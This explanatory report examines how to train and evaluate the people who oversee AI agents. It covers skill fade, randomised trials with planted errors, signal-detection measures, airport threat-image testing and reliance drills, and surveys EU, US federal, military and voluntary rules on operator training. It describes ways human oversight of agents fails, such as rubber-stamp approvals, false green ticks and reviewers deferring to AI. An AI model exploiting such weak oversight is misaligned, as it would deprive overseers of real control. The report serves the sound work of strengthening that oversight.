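Macnamara and colleagues warn that people may not notice their skills fading, because the work they produce with AI still looks good. Regular practice at the underlying work might solve this, but an ordinary course about agents would not. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that operators regularly do their work without AI, and the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that institutions should require such practice instead of leaving it to individuals. American aviation authorities already encourage pilots to fly by hand periodically.

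Such practice takes up time that the agent was supposed to save, and it may not work. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to the loss of skills. An employer should probably start with the skills operators need to catch serious errors. For the office agent, that might mean closing a few projects by hand each month.

### Do courses go out of date?

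Some of what operators learn about agents can become outdated within months. When Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the automatic check in March, users had to approve every command and file change by default. Anthropic made the check available to all users in July and turned it on by default for new sessions on several plans in August. A course recorded in February on reading approval requests would have described a screen that many users rarely saw six months later.

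Examples of errors also go out of date quickly. The World Economic Forum notes that the best AI systems solved under 5% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, when it appeared in 2023. Leading systems now solve well over 90% of a version checked by people for quality. An operator trained to look for an older model's clumsy mistakes may be falsely reassured when she finds none in a newer model's work.

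Training may also prevent fewer errors as models improve. If the error rate in the earlier example fell from 1% to 0.1%, the same course would stop 0.06 errors a week instead of 0.6, even if operators reviewed everything. Operators would also see fewer failures, which tends to make people check less. However, companies may give better agents more work and more important tasks, so the remaining errors could still be serious.

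Other content should last longer. The fly researcher's check on leg movements works whichever model did the analysis, and an operator will still need to know how to stop an agent and whom to call. An employer could teach these skills in depth and keep product instructions short enough to replace whenever a product changes. For someone who took the February course, a five-minute update in August would have been more useful than repeating the whole course a year later.

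## How should an operator training programme be evaluated?

An employer can test whether a course works by randomly choosing which operators take it first, planting known errors in the agent's ordinary work, and comparing how many each group catches. The employer also has to count the good actions operators wrongly block. Detecting a modest improvement takes well over a hundred operators, so most small firms can't do it alone.

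### Why the usual measures fall short

Most companies can easily collect completion records, satisfaction surveys and quiz results, but none of these measure what operators do at work. The experiments by Dissanayake and colleagues and by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed that asking operators how confident they feel is no better.

There is also no good ready-made test. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found 16 scales of AI literacy, only three of which measured performance. It also cites a review that found no validated test of the full set of skills for controlling agents, such as setting permissions and recovering from errors. Peh and colleagues are designing their own test, so they have a reason to criticise existing ones, but their main objection is sound, because someone can know that language models invent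 facts and still miss an invented fact when time is short.

Laboratory research has a related weakness. Dhanorkar and colleagues point out that most experiments on overseeing AI use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures of performance. An employer can do better by evaluating operators on the real job they already do.

### Running the trial

Suppose a company has 150 people operating the office agent and wants to know whether a half-day course helps them catch its mistakes. Before the course starts, the company should write down the main outcome it will measure, the test dates and the method of analysis, so that nobody can later pick whichever measure happened to improve.

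The company then randomly picks 75 operators to take the course now and 75 to take it in eight months. Everyone eventually gets the training, and during those eight months the second group shows what happens without it. Many studies of AI training could not show this. If the law requires everyone to train immediately, the company can randomly assign people to the old course or a new one. That would show which course is better, but not whether either is better than no training.

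If operators sit together and swap tips, the company should assign whole teams instead of individuals. Both groups also need the same version of the agent, the same permissions and a similar workload throughout. If an update makes the agent more reliable, both groups should get it on the same day.

Over the ten weeks after the course, every operator in both groups receives ten seeded errors, about one a week, among their usual work. For example, the agent might propose deleting the folder of a client whose project is still open, or address an invoice to the wrong company. Half the errors should be of kinds the course covered and half of new kinds, to show whether the training also helps operators catch errors it did not cover. A specialist who does not know which operators took the course then reviews the actions that operators blocked and decides which of those actions were acceptable.

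The company should compare everyone it assigned to the course, including those who didn't finish, with everyone it did not assign. Suppose the course has no effect and only 60% of the operators assigned to it finish. The finishers are careful people who would have caught 50% of errors anyway, while the others catch 25%. Together they catch 40%, the same as the untrained group, but comparing only the finishers with that group would show a gain of 10 points. Many operators may not finish, just as most staff closed the phishing pages. Seeded errors help because they also test operators who skipped the course.

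Five months after the course, the company repeats the test with ten new errors for each operator. The result would show whether running the course once a year is enough.

### More cautious or better at judging?

Suppose untrained operators catch 40% of errors and wrongly block 5% of good actions, while trained operators catch 60% and wrongly block 15%. Training has changed operators' behaviour, but the catch rate alone can't show whether it has improved their judgement.

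Signal detection theory, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies to people monitoring AI systems, separates the two. It assumes that every action arouses some degree of suspicion and that the operator stops anything above a certain threshold. Wrong actions arouse more suspicion on average, but some look harmless and some good actions look odd. An operator who lowers the threshold catches more errors and also blocks more good actions. An operator whose judgement improves sees a wider gap between good and bad actions. The usual measure of that gap is d-prime:

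d-prime = z(catch rate) − z(false-stop rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.64. D-prime is −0.25 − (−1.64), or 1.39, for the untrained operators and 0.25 − (−1.04), or 1.29, for the trained ones. By this measure, the course made people more cautious but no better at telling good actions from bad. Untrained operators who lowered their threshold for blocking until they blocked 15% of good actions would have caught about 64% of the errors.

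Extra caution can still be worthwhile. If the office agent takes 1,000 actions a week and 10 are wrong, the trained operators stop two more errors and block 99 more good actions. A company that loses $5,000 from each error might accept about 50 needless stops to prevent one error. But it might get the same result more cheaply by telling operators to stop anything doubtful than by training them.

D-prime can also mislead, because it assumes that suspicion varies as much among bad actions as among good ones. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, tested this with 31 airport security officers, who inspected 128 simulated X-ray images. When the researchers told the officers to call for a search more readily, d-prime fell, although the instruction should not have changed their ability. An alternative measure,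 d_a, stayed the same. It allows suspicion to vary more among bags that contain a threat, which makes sense if some weapons are much harder to spot than others.

An agent's errors probably vary in difficulty too. In the example, the version of d_a that stayed constant in this experiment would rise from about 0.89 to 1.06, so the course would have slightly improved operators' judgement after all. Sterchi and colleagues recommend calculating a version of d_a alongside d-prime. A company could also ask operators to rate how suspicious each action looks. These ratings would show how the two rates change together, so the company wouldn't have to rely on the assumptions behind either measure.

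Training may mostly make people more doubtful. Bad News is an online game in which players learn the tricks of misinformation by spreading it themselves. *Good News about Bad News* reported clear success in a randomised experiment because players rated fake headlines as less reliable afterwards. But *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) reanalysed this and similar experiments and found that, in all but two cases, players had become more doubtful of headlines in general and no better at telling true from false.

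One of the two exceptions was a study of 1,002 people in India. Everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so the second set might have been easier to judge. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the test with 150 Indian participants and randomly varied which set came first, and the improvement disappeared. A company that tests operators before and after a course should therefore also vary which seeded errors come first.

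Some training improves judgement. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation* reports three randomised trials with 2,326 people, in which a game about vaccine misinformation made players better at telling such misinformation from other content.

### How many operators are enough?

A small trial can easily miss a real improvement. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. They also usually set a 5% significance level, so a useless course would appear to have an effect one time in twenty. With these settings, each group needs about this many seeded errors:

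7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the catch rate without training and p₂ is the rate with it. For a rise from 40% to 50%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or about 385 seeded errors per group.

That would be enough if each error went to a different operator. Ten errors given to one operator provide less information than one given to each of ten operators, because a careful person tends to catch most of hers. If each operator gets ten errors and her results correlate with each other at 0.1, the company has to multiply the total by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.9. It then needs about 730 seeded errors, and so 73 operators, in each group.

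| Rise in catch rate | Seeded errors per group, if independent | Seeded errors per group, at ten per operator | Operators per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 46% | 1,065 | 2,020 | 202 |
| 40% to 50% | 385 | 730 | 73 |
| 40% to 60% | 94 | 180 | 18 |

The company with 150 operators can therefore detect a gain of 10 points, but would probably miss a gain of 6 points, which is what it might expect based on clinical training. Analysing new kinds of error separately would use only half the data, so it could detect only larger differences.

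Planting more errors helps less than adding operators. If each operator faced 20 planted errors instead of ten, the trial would still need 56 operators per group to detect a 10-point gain. Even with unlimited errors, it would need about 39. Assigning whole teams instead of individuals increases the number needed. If teams have eight members and teammates' results correlate at just 0.02, each group needs about 127 operators, or 16 teams.

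A firm with 40 operators could reliably detect only a gain of about 19 points or more, so a trial that found no clear effect would not show that the course had failed. To detect a smaller gain, ten firms with 15 operators each could run the same trial together, randomly assigning operators within each firm so that differences between firms do not distort the result. A small firm working alone would do better to test a change that might have a much larger effect, such as software that highlights every irreversible action.

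### What airports have learned from planted weapons

Airports have used planted threats for more than twenty years. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the security officer notices. When the officer presses a button to report a threat, the software reveals whether it was a test.

The best evidence that these tests measure how well officers detect real threats comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. They analysed about 1.2 million test images shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers who scored one standard deviation higher on the test images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

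However, officers caught 79% of the items in covert tests, a smaller share than they caught of the test images. An operator who catches 60% of seeded errors may likewise catch less than 60% of real ones. Seeded errors are therefore more reliable for comparing two groups than for estimating how many real errors get through.

Seeded errors are also poor at grading individuals unless each operator is tested on many of them. Buser and colleagues found that an officer needed about 100 test images for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between officers. They recommend at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the officer, which took 214 images on average. By their formula, ten images would give a reliability of only about 0.2. Testing 75 trained operators on ten seeded errors each can therefore show whether the group improved, but not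 which operators need another course.

The same data imply a correlation of about 0.02, so the 0.1 used in the sample-size calculation may be too pessimistic. The lower figure would reduce the number of operators needed per group from 73 to 46. But the data come from certified officers doing one standard task, and people who operate agents probably differ more in skill. A short pilot would give a company a better estimate.

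Test images also became less informative over time. As average scores rose towards 90%, officers' results bunched near the top, and the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether officers had improved or had come to recognise the images, and they recommend replacing the easiest ones. An earlier study, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommends using a large set of images that is representative of real threats and allowing for how hard each image is.

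Some planted threats look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 officers rated 600 test images, and about a third showed a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems appeared in 65% of the images where the software added the threat to loose items in a tray, but in 8% of those where it added the threat to a bag. If officers learn to look for the flaws, their scores will rise while their ability to find weapons stays the same.

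The people responsible for training should not be the only ones checking its results. *Aviation Security* (2016), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that the agency in charge of airport security found one of its own covert testing programmes unreliable, with pass rates that were probably higher than officers' true performance. The agency then hired a contractor to run independent tests. Results from the planted images were also incomplete, because some airports' software did not upload them automatically.

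### Planting errors in an agent's work

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose something similar for AI. In a reliance drill, an organisation secretly adds a mistake to an AI system's output and sees whether the user notices. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) mention drills in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as one way to monitor over-reliance, but cite no evidence that they work. Hunter and colleagues proposed a randomised trial with at least 150 medical students to test whether drills reduce over-reliance, but did not run it.

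Researchers have already planted errors in an agent's work for other purposes. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) put 36 errors into a scientific paper that an agent had written, then gave reviewers an hour to find them. Every reviewer saw the same errors, so no group had easier ones to find.

A company can make seeded errors realistic by copying mistakes its agent has made before. Hunter and colleagues suggest prompting the model to produce mistakes, which is quicker. Someone should then check that each one is neither obvious nor impossible to find. A missed error doesn't prove over-reliance if the operator could not have found it without the agent.

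The company should also check whether the agent can find the error itself. Peh and colleagues recommend testing what an AI system can do alone before using a task to assess people, and testing again whenever the model changes. If the office agent reliably finds a planted error when asked to review its work, operators can pass just by asking for a review. That is a good way to catch the error at work, but the company could automate the request instead of training people to make it.

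Planting errors also changes how people search. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes, and only 10% of displays contained one. The students found more of these rare targets when the researchers added 50 displays that all contained a T and told them afterwards where it was. Later experiments suggested that the added displays helped mainly by making targets seem more common, and that the benefit depended on how closely the planted targets matched the real ones.

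Both groups in a training trial therefore need the same number and kinds of seeded errors. Even then, the trial measures what the course adds for people who are already being tested, which may be less than it would add for others. Keeping seeded errors rare reduces this problem. Adding one seeded error a week to the office agent's 1,000 weekly actions would raise its error rate only from 1% to 1.1%.

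Operators may also start to dismiss real faults as tests. Buser and colleagues warn that officers may assume a bag is safe once the software shows no planted threat in it. A company should tell operators that tests take place, but not when, and ask them to report every suspected error in the same way.

Drills can also damage trust. Hunter and colleagues warn that staff may become anxious, reject good advice from the AI system or switch to one that nobody monitors. They recommend explaining the purpose of each drill afterwards. The explanation should identify the planted errors, or operators will think the agent is less reliable than it is. Punishing staff for their results would probably make these problems worse.

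Above all, a planted error must not cause harm. In Hunter and colleagues' example, an AI system drafts emails to patients and the drill adds a medical mistake to one in every thousand. The software prevents the doctor from sending those emails, and doctors can suspend drills if something urgent comes up. For the office agent, the software should likewise block any planted deletion or message after the operator approves it. Where a mistake could be disastrous, as in the control of nuclear weapons, Hunter and colleagues would allow drills only in a separate training environment. Operators may be more alert there than in their usual work, but the added safety justifies that drawback.

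### Why incident counts rarely settle the matter

The company wants to prevent incidents, but they are usually too rare to evaluate the course by counting how many happen with and without it. A rise in the catch rate from 40% to 46% would reduce the errors that get through by only a tenth. To detect a reduction of that size in incidents with the same statistical power, the company would need about 1,500 incidents in the untrained group, even if each one were independent. If the course halved the number of incidents, the company would still need about 47 in that group.

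Training may also change what people report. A course that encourages operators to admit mistakes could increase the number of recorded incidents while reducing harm. Bengio and colleagues note that a lack of incident reporting and monitoring makes it hard to tell how effective current AI risk management is.

Near misses are more common than incidents. For example, someone might restore a deleted folder before anyone needs it, or notice the wrong client's address on a draft. A company can encourage operators to report near misses, but the number of reports also depends on how willing operators are to make them. Logs depend less on that willingness, so logged differences between the two groups in restored files, corrected drafts or the time taken to stop a run can support the results from seeded errors. However, a restored file may also mean that someone changed their mind.

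A specialist can check a random sample of approvals to measure real failures as well as to give feedback, but finding those failures is slow. If 1% of proposed actions contain an error, and operators catch 40% of those errors and wrongly stop 5% of sound actions, only about one approved action in 160 would contain an error. The search is more practical if the specialist concentrates on the riskiest types of action, using the same types for both groups.

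Even one incident can help a company improve its operator training. If an operator watched an agent delete the wrong folder and did not know how to stop it, the next course should have operators practise stopping an agent. If the deletion finished before anyone could have reacted, the company should change the agent's permissions instead.

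## Where do regulators and companies rely on operator training?

Many rules on AI require trained operators, but very few require evidence that the training works. The European Union weakened its general duty to train staff in July 2026 and postponed its stricter duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. American federal agencies must already train and assess the people who run their most consequential AI systems, though agencies can avoid the requirement by classifying a system differently. AI developers mostly tell users to check an agent's work without finding out whether users are able to check it.

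### The EU's general training duty

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, places most of its duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, while a deployer uses one in its work. The Act's definition of "operator", given in Eduverse's copy of the official text, *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, covers these organisations, along with importers and distributors, but not the person who supervises the system.

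Article 4 of the EU AI Act applies to every provider and deployer, whatever the system's level of risk. From February 2025 it required them to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and anyone else who used AI on their behalf. AI literacy means the skills, knowledge and understanding to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, its risks and the harm it can cause. An operator who meets this definition could still approve an agent's mistake, such as deleting the wrong folder.

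*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this wording on 27 July 2026. Organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. They must still consider what their staff already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect, as the side-by-side comparison in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

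According to the regulation's preamble, strict obligations did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller firms. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published a proposal in November 2025 that would have removed the duty from companies altogether and only instructed the Commission and national governments to encourage AI literacy, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The European Parliament insisted on keeping a duty, and the final text uses its "support" wording almost unchanged.

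The new wording probably changes less in practice than it seems to. Under the old wording, the European Commission did not expect organisations to issue training certificates, and Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, reports that they could keep internal records instead. But the Commission warned that asking staff to read a system's instructions might be "ineffective and insufficient". It now has to publish new examples of how to comply, which may or may not repeat that warning. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) expects organisations to document their training and awareness programmes but not to certify anyone's competence.

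The old wording also probably did not make operators much safer. Enforcing a "sufficient level" with a quiz would have measured knowledge, which only weakly predicts how people work. The more important loss is that authorities can no longer use Article 4 to require each operator to meet a standard of performance. They could in principle have done so before, though nothing in the Commission's guidance suggested that they would.

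### Stricter duties for high-risk systems

The Act's high-risk category covers certain uses of AI in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, as well as some AI built into regulated products. An office agent that files documents is probably not high-risk, so only Article 4 would require training for its operator. Using the same agent to rank job applicants would probably make it high-risk.

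For high-risk systems, Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This wording, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, is better than Article 4's because it covers authority and support, which a course cannot supply. A trained operator who isn't allowed to stop the system would not satisfy it. But the article does not define competence or require a test, and it leaves deployers free to organise oversight as they like. Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, which would give them most of the data they need for feedback to operators.

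*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the amended Act, is mainly about design. It requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness alone is a weak safeguard, since Skitka's students still made commission errors after learning about the bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the requirement will be hard to enforce and that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Even if an inspector confirms that a warning appears on the screen, they cannot check whether a tired operator has it in mind.

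Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, such as by matching faces in a crowd to a database. Two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities. In Skitka's experiment, pairs made as many errors as individuals, but the pairs worked together, so separate checks might do better.

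The European Commission's *Article 9* lists training last among the measures it requires of providers. They must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible, then control the risks that remain, and finally give deployers information and, "where appropriate, training". The hierarchy of controls in workplace safety follows much the same order.

Article 9 also requires providers to test the system before they sell it, against measures and thresholds set in advance. The Act does not require a similar test of the people who oversee the system. So a provider may have to show how often its hiring software makes mistakes, but the deployer does not have to show how many of those mistakes its staff catch.

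None of these three articles applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Developers may update an agent every few weeks, so whether it stays exempt will depend on which updates count as significant.

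### American federal agencies

The main American rule for the government's own use of AI is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must give the people who operate these systems "sufficient and periodic training, assessment, and oversight" so that they can interpret the output, act on it and manage the risks. The training must be specific to the system and how the agency uses it.

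This rule is better than the EU's Article 4 in two respects. It requires agencies to assess operators as well as train them, and it doesn't let them give everyone the same general course on AI. But it sets no pass mark and lets each agency decide how often to train people and what to assess, so an agency could comply by testing only whether operators know the software's menus.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt this and the other minimum practices, such as testing before deployment, or stop using the system. The trade publication FedScoop asked 28 agencies whether they had complied. Several had, including NASA and the Department of Labor. Others still had work to do or had reclassified some of their systems, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline.

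Reclassifying a system as not high-impact can remove the training requirement. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, told agencies in August that AI used to evaluate job applicants is usually not high-impact. OPM reasoned that the AI's output is generally not a principal basis for the decision if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result.

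An agency can drop the requirement to train reviewers because a person reviews the decision, even though the training was meant to make that review reliable. OPM adds that human oversight alone is not enough and that the official's own review has to justify the decision. That is reasonable if officials reach their own view. But physicians often gave up correct answers when a language model contradicted them, so an agency should not assume that a review is independent without testing it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, objected that summaries and recommendations about a candidate will obviously affect who gets the job.

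Agencies can also waive requirements. Under the OMB memorandum, an agency's chief AI officer must justify each waiver in writing with a risk assessment of that system, renew it every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. A Department of Homeland Security directive, in force since September, lets the department's chief AI officer waive any part of it. According to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026), critics object that these waivers need no independent review or public notice and never expire. But the directive requires waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions should still protect training for high-impact systems. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, doubts that this will stop a determined official.

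### Autonomous weapons

The EU Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military purposes, and the OMB memorandum does not cover national security systems. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sets American policy on autonomous weapons. Its 2023 version requires that these weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, and operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed services must make sure that operators and commanders understand what a weapon can and cannot do in realistic conditions.

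The directive combines this training with realistic testing of the weapon and, for some types, approval by senior officials before development and before use. So it does not treat a trained operator as a substitute for a reliable system. But "appropriate" is open to interpretation, and the directive does not say how often an operator must notice that a weapon has chosen the wrong target.

### Standards and voluntary frameworks

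Several voluntary documents give more detailed guidance. The most relevant to agents is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026. The US standards agency NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. ISO 14971 is the main standard for managing the risks of medical devices.

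| Document | Who needs training | What the training is for | What the organisation must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's agentic AI framework | People who oversee or use agents | Recognising common failures and using agents responsibly | Regular checks that human oversight still works |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Staff and partners with duties in managing AI risk | Carrying out those duties | A documented process for assessing operators' proficiency |
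| ISO/IEC 42001 | Anyone whose work affects how well the organisation manages AI | Whatever competence the organisation decides they need | Records of competence and an evaluation of whether the training worked |
| ISO 14971 | Users of the device, where appropriate | Using the device safely | Evidence that measures to control risk are effective |

On paper, these documents ask for more evidence than the EU's Article 4 does. ISO/IEC 42001 even requires organisations to evaluate whether their training worked. But each organisation chooses its own measure, so an auditor might accept positive feedback from trainees or a good average quiz score. Certification covers the organisation's management system, not the skill of the people who approve an agent's actions.

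Singapore's voluntary framework is the only one of the four written specifically for agents. It recommends limiting what an agent can do and access before relying on people to supervise it, and requiring human approval at important points. It also notes that people may approve actions too readily once they trust an agent, and checking whether oversight still works is the right response to that risk.

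ISO 14971 uses the same order as the EU's Article 9. Manufacturers should make the device safe by design, then add protective measures such as alarms, and only then rely on safety information and training. The standard is formally voluntary, but regulators in many countries expect manufacturers to follow it or do something equivalent.

The US Food and Drug Administration also recommends a way to test whether training on medical devices works. Under its 2016 guidance, manufacturers of devices where a mistake could cause serious harm should watch at least 15 people from each user group carry out the critical tasks. These people should first receive the same training as real users and then have time to forget some of it. If they still make dangerous mistakes, the manufacturer may have to change the design.

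An agent's developer could do something similar before release by giving ordinary users its usual instructions and then testing whether they stop a planted deletion. Fifteen people are too few to estimate precisely what share of users would stop it, but enough to reveal a serious problem. If only 14% of users would stop the deletion, about the rate Anthropic found among its paid testers, the chance that eight or more of 15 would do so is less than one in a thousand.

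### What developers ask of users

AI developers rely on attentive users in their terms, their instructions and the safety reports they publish with new products. In its terms of use, OpenAI has told customers to check that output is accurate and suitable before using or sharing it, with human review where appropriate. Anthropic has made users responsible, in its documentation for Claude Code, for reviewing proposed commands before approving them. Neither document requires users to take a course or show that they can judge what they are approving.

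The companies require expertise for riskier uses. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 requires a qualified professional to review certain advice and decisions in fields such as law, medicine and finance before they reach the public. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 bans tailored legal or medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Requiring knowledge of the subject makes sense, since the more skilled programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed more of the silent faults. But a medical licence doesn't show that a doctor will keep checking the system's work after it has been right 200 times.

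Developers have also built products that require users to pay attention. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a general-purpose web agent, in July 2025, its safety measures included asking users to confirm consequential actions and requiring them to watch while the agent did certain sensitive tasks. Such measures are more dependable than a sentence in the terms of use, because the agent cannot proceed if nobody responds. They still depend on what the user notices, since software can check that someone has clicked "confirm" but not that they have read, for example, the address on an email.

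Anthropic relies on operators less now that an automatic check handles most approvals in Claude Code. But it still relies on users to review high-stakes changes to live systems, and it doesn't test whether they can review them competently.

This may be unavoidable for a product with millions of users, since a developer cannot test every user. The developer could still publish how many errors typical users catch. How often an agent asks for confirmation is weak evidence of safety if most people then say yes.

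### Do oversight rules excuse unsafe systems?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that they rest on the mistaken assumption that people will notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes. Research suggests that people mostly cannot do this. They defer to bad advice, override good advice and cannot reliably tell the two apart.

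If that is true, an oversight rule makes a flawed system look acceptable without protecting the public. A government agency can answer criticism by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. The agency and the company that sold the system can then avoid responsibility for its mistakes, because that person was supposed to catch them.

Green would require agencies to explain why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they use the system. The public or its representatives would then review the case and could reject it. An agency that relies on staff training would need evidence such as a trial showing that trained staff catch the system's errors, not just a promise to train them.

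Green's first claim is too strong if it means that people cannot oversee AI at all. Programmers found some of an agent's silent faults, and seeing a machine fail helped people catch its next failure of the same kind. These results do support the weaker claim that nobody should assume oversight works without measuring it, and his proposal depends only on that.

OPM's advice on hiring illustrates the second part of Green's argument. Under that advice, having a human reviewer takes the software out of the category that requires testing, an impact assessment and monitoring. This shows that officials use human review as a reason to require fewer other safeguards, as Green feared, though it does not prove that agencies will buy worse software as a result.

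The main uncertainty is what would happen without oversight rules. If agencies would otherwise reject a flawed system, the rules do harm by making it acceptable. If they would use it anyway, an imperfect reviewer is better than none, provided that the harm prevented by blocking bad decisions outweighs the value lost by blocking good ones. Green's argument is therefore most persuasive for decisions that governments could reasonably leave to people, such as whom to hire, and less persuasive for an office agent that a company will use regardless of what the law requires.

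### Who takes the blame?

The term "moral crumple zone", which Passi and Singh apply to AI agents, comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system may similarly absorb the blame for an accident they had limited control over, which protects the system's reputation and its makers.

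One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light in the control room suggested that the valve was closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, which made the accident much worse. A presidential commission concluded that their actions were the main reason a minor incident became serious, but it also blamed poor training, confusing procedures and the design of the control room.

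AI agents can mislead people in the same way, for instance with false green ticks like those on Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' display. If an operator approves work because of a false tick, the record will show her name and the time, but it may not show what the screen led her to believe.

Training can add to this danger, because an employer can point to a certificate after an accident. The certificate doesn't show whether the course was good or how much time the operator had for each review.

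The EU Act offers some protection against this because its duties fall on organisations. Once Article 26 applies, a deployer that gave an operator a certificate but no time or authority would arguably be breaking it, though the Act does not prevent the deployer from disciplining the operator as well. Developers' terms increase the risk by making the customer responsible for checking, since a company may pass that responsibility down to the most junior person in the chain.

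Employers could reduce the problem by recording the conditions of each approval, including what the operator could see, how many other requests were waiting and whether she had the power to refuse. After an accident, an investigator could then tell whether a careful person in her position would have caught the error. Blame is sometimes fair, for instance if an operator had plenty of time and ignored a clear warning.

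### The case for keeping training duties

Defenders of training requirements can argue that training costs so little that even a small benefit could justify it. A half-day course for 150 operators takes 75 working days, which probably costs far less than redesigning the agent. But because the course is cheap, a company looking for the easiest way to satisfy a regulator will choose it even where changing the agent's permissions would prevent many more errors. The argument holds only if the rule makes companies consider design first, as Article 9 does.

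A second reply is that other safeguards depend on people trained, for example, to configure a sandbox, stop a run or report a faulty agent. Training can plausibly teach these skills, so a rule requiring them would have better evidence behind it than a general duty to promote AI literacy.

Finally, a training duty can give a company someone who is able to act when an agent goes wrong. Before a company can train the people responsible for an agent, it has to decide who they are, which many companies may not have done. Article 26 also requires that these people have authority and support. If an agent starts emailing the wrong clients, a named employee who can stop it without asking permission is useful even if she is only average at spotting errors. This is the most convincing of the three replies, although most of the benefit comes from assigning responsibility and authority, not from the training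 itself.

None of these replies answers Green's objection that an agency may use a trained reviewer as an excuse to skip other safeguards. A regulator could address it by refusing to exempt a system from testing just because a person reviews its output. The OMB memorandum partly does this, since it allows agencies to classify a system as high-impact even if a person oversees the decision.

### Courses, tests and licences

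Some industries require operators to demonstrate competence, not just attend training. To become an airline captain in the United States, a pilot must pass written and flying tests and qualify separately on each type of large aircraft they fly. Captains must then pass a proficiency check every year, with another check or a simulator session in between.

Nuclear reactor operators may be a closer comparison, because much of their work is supervising an automated plant. American operators must pass a written and a practical exam to get a licence. To keep it, they must continue training and pass an operating test every year, usually on a simulator. The operators at Three Mile Island were licensed, but the test had not prepared them for the failure they faced. After the accident, the industry relied much more on realistic simulators.

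Other licences fall in between. Commercial drone pilots in the United States must pass a written test but don't have to take a flying test, and since 2021 they have been able to stay current by taking a free online course every two years. Doctors must pass demanding exams to qualify, but after that many American states require only a set number of hours of continuing education. EU rules are stricter on the skill that matters most for overseeing agents, because they require airport security officers who read X-ray images to pass a test of recognising threats in them.

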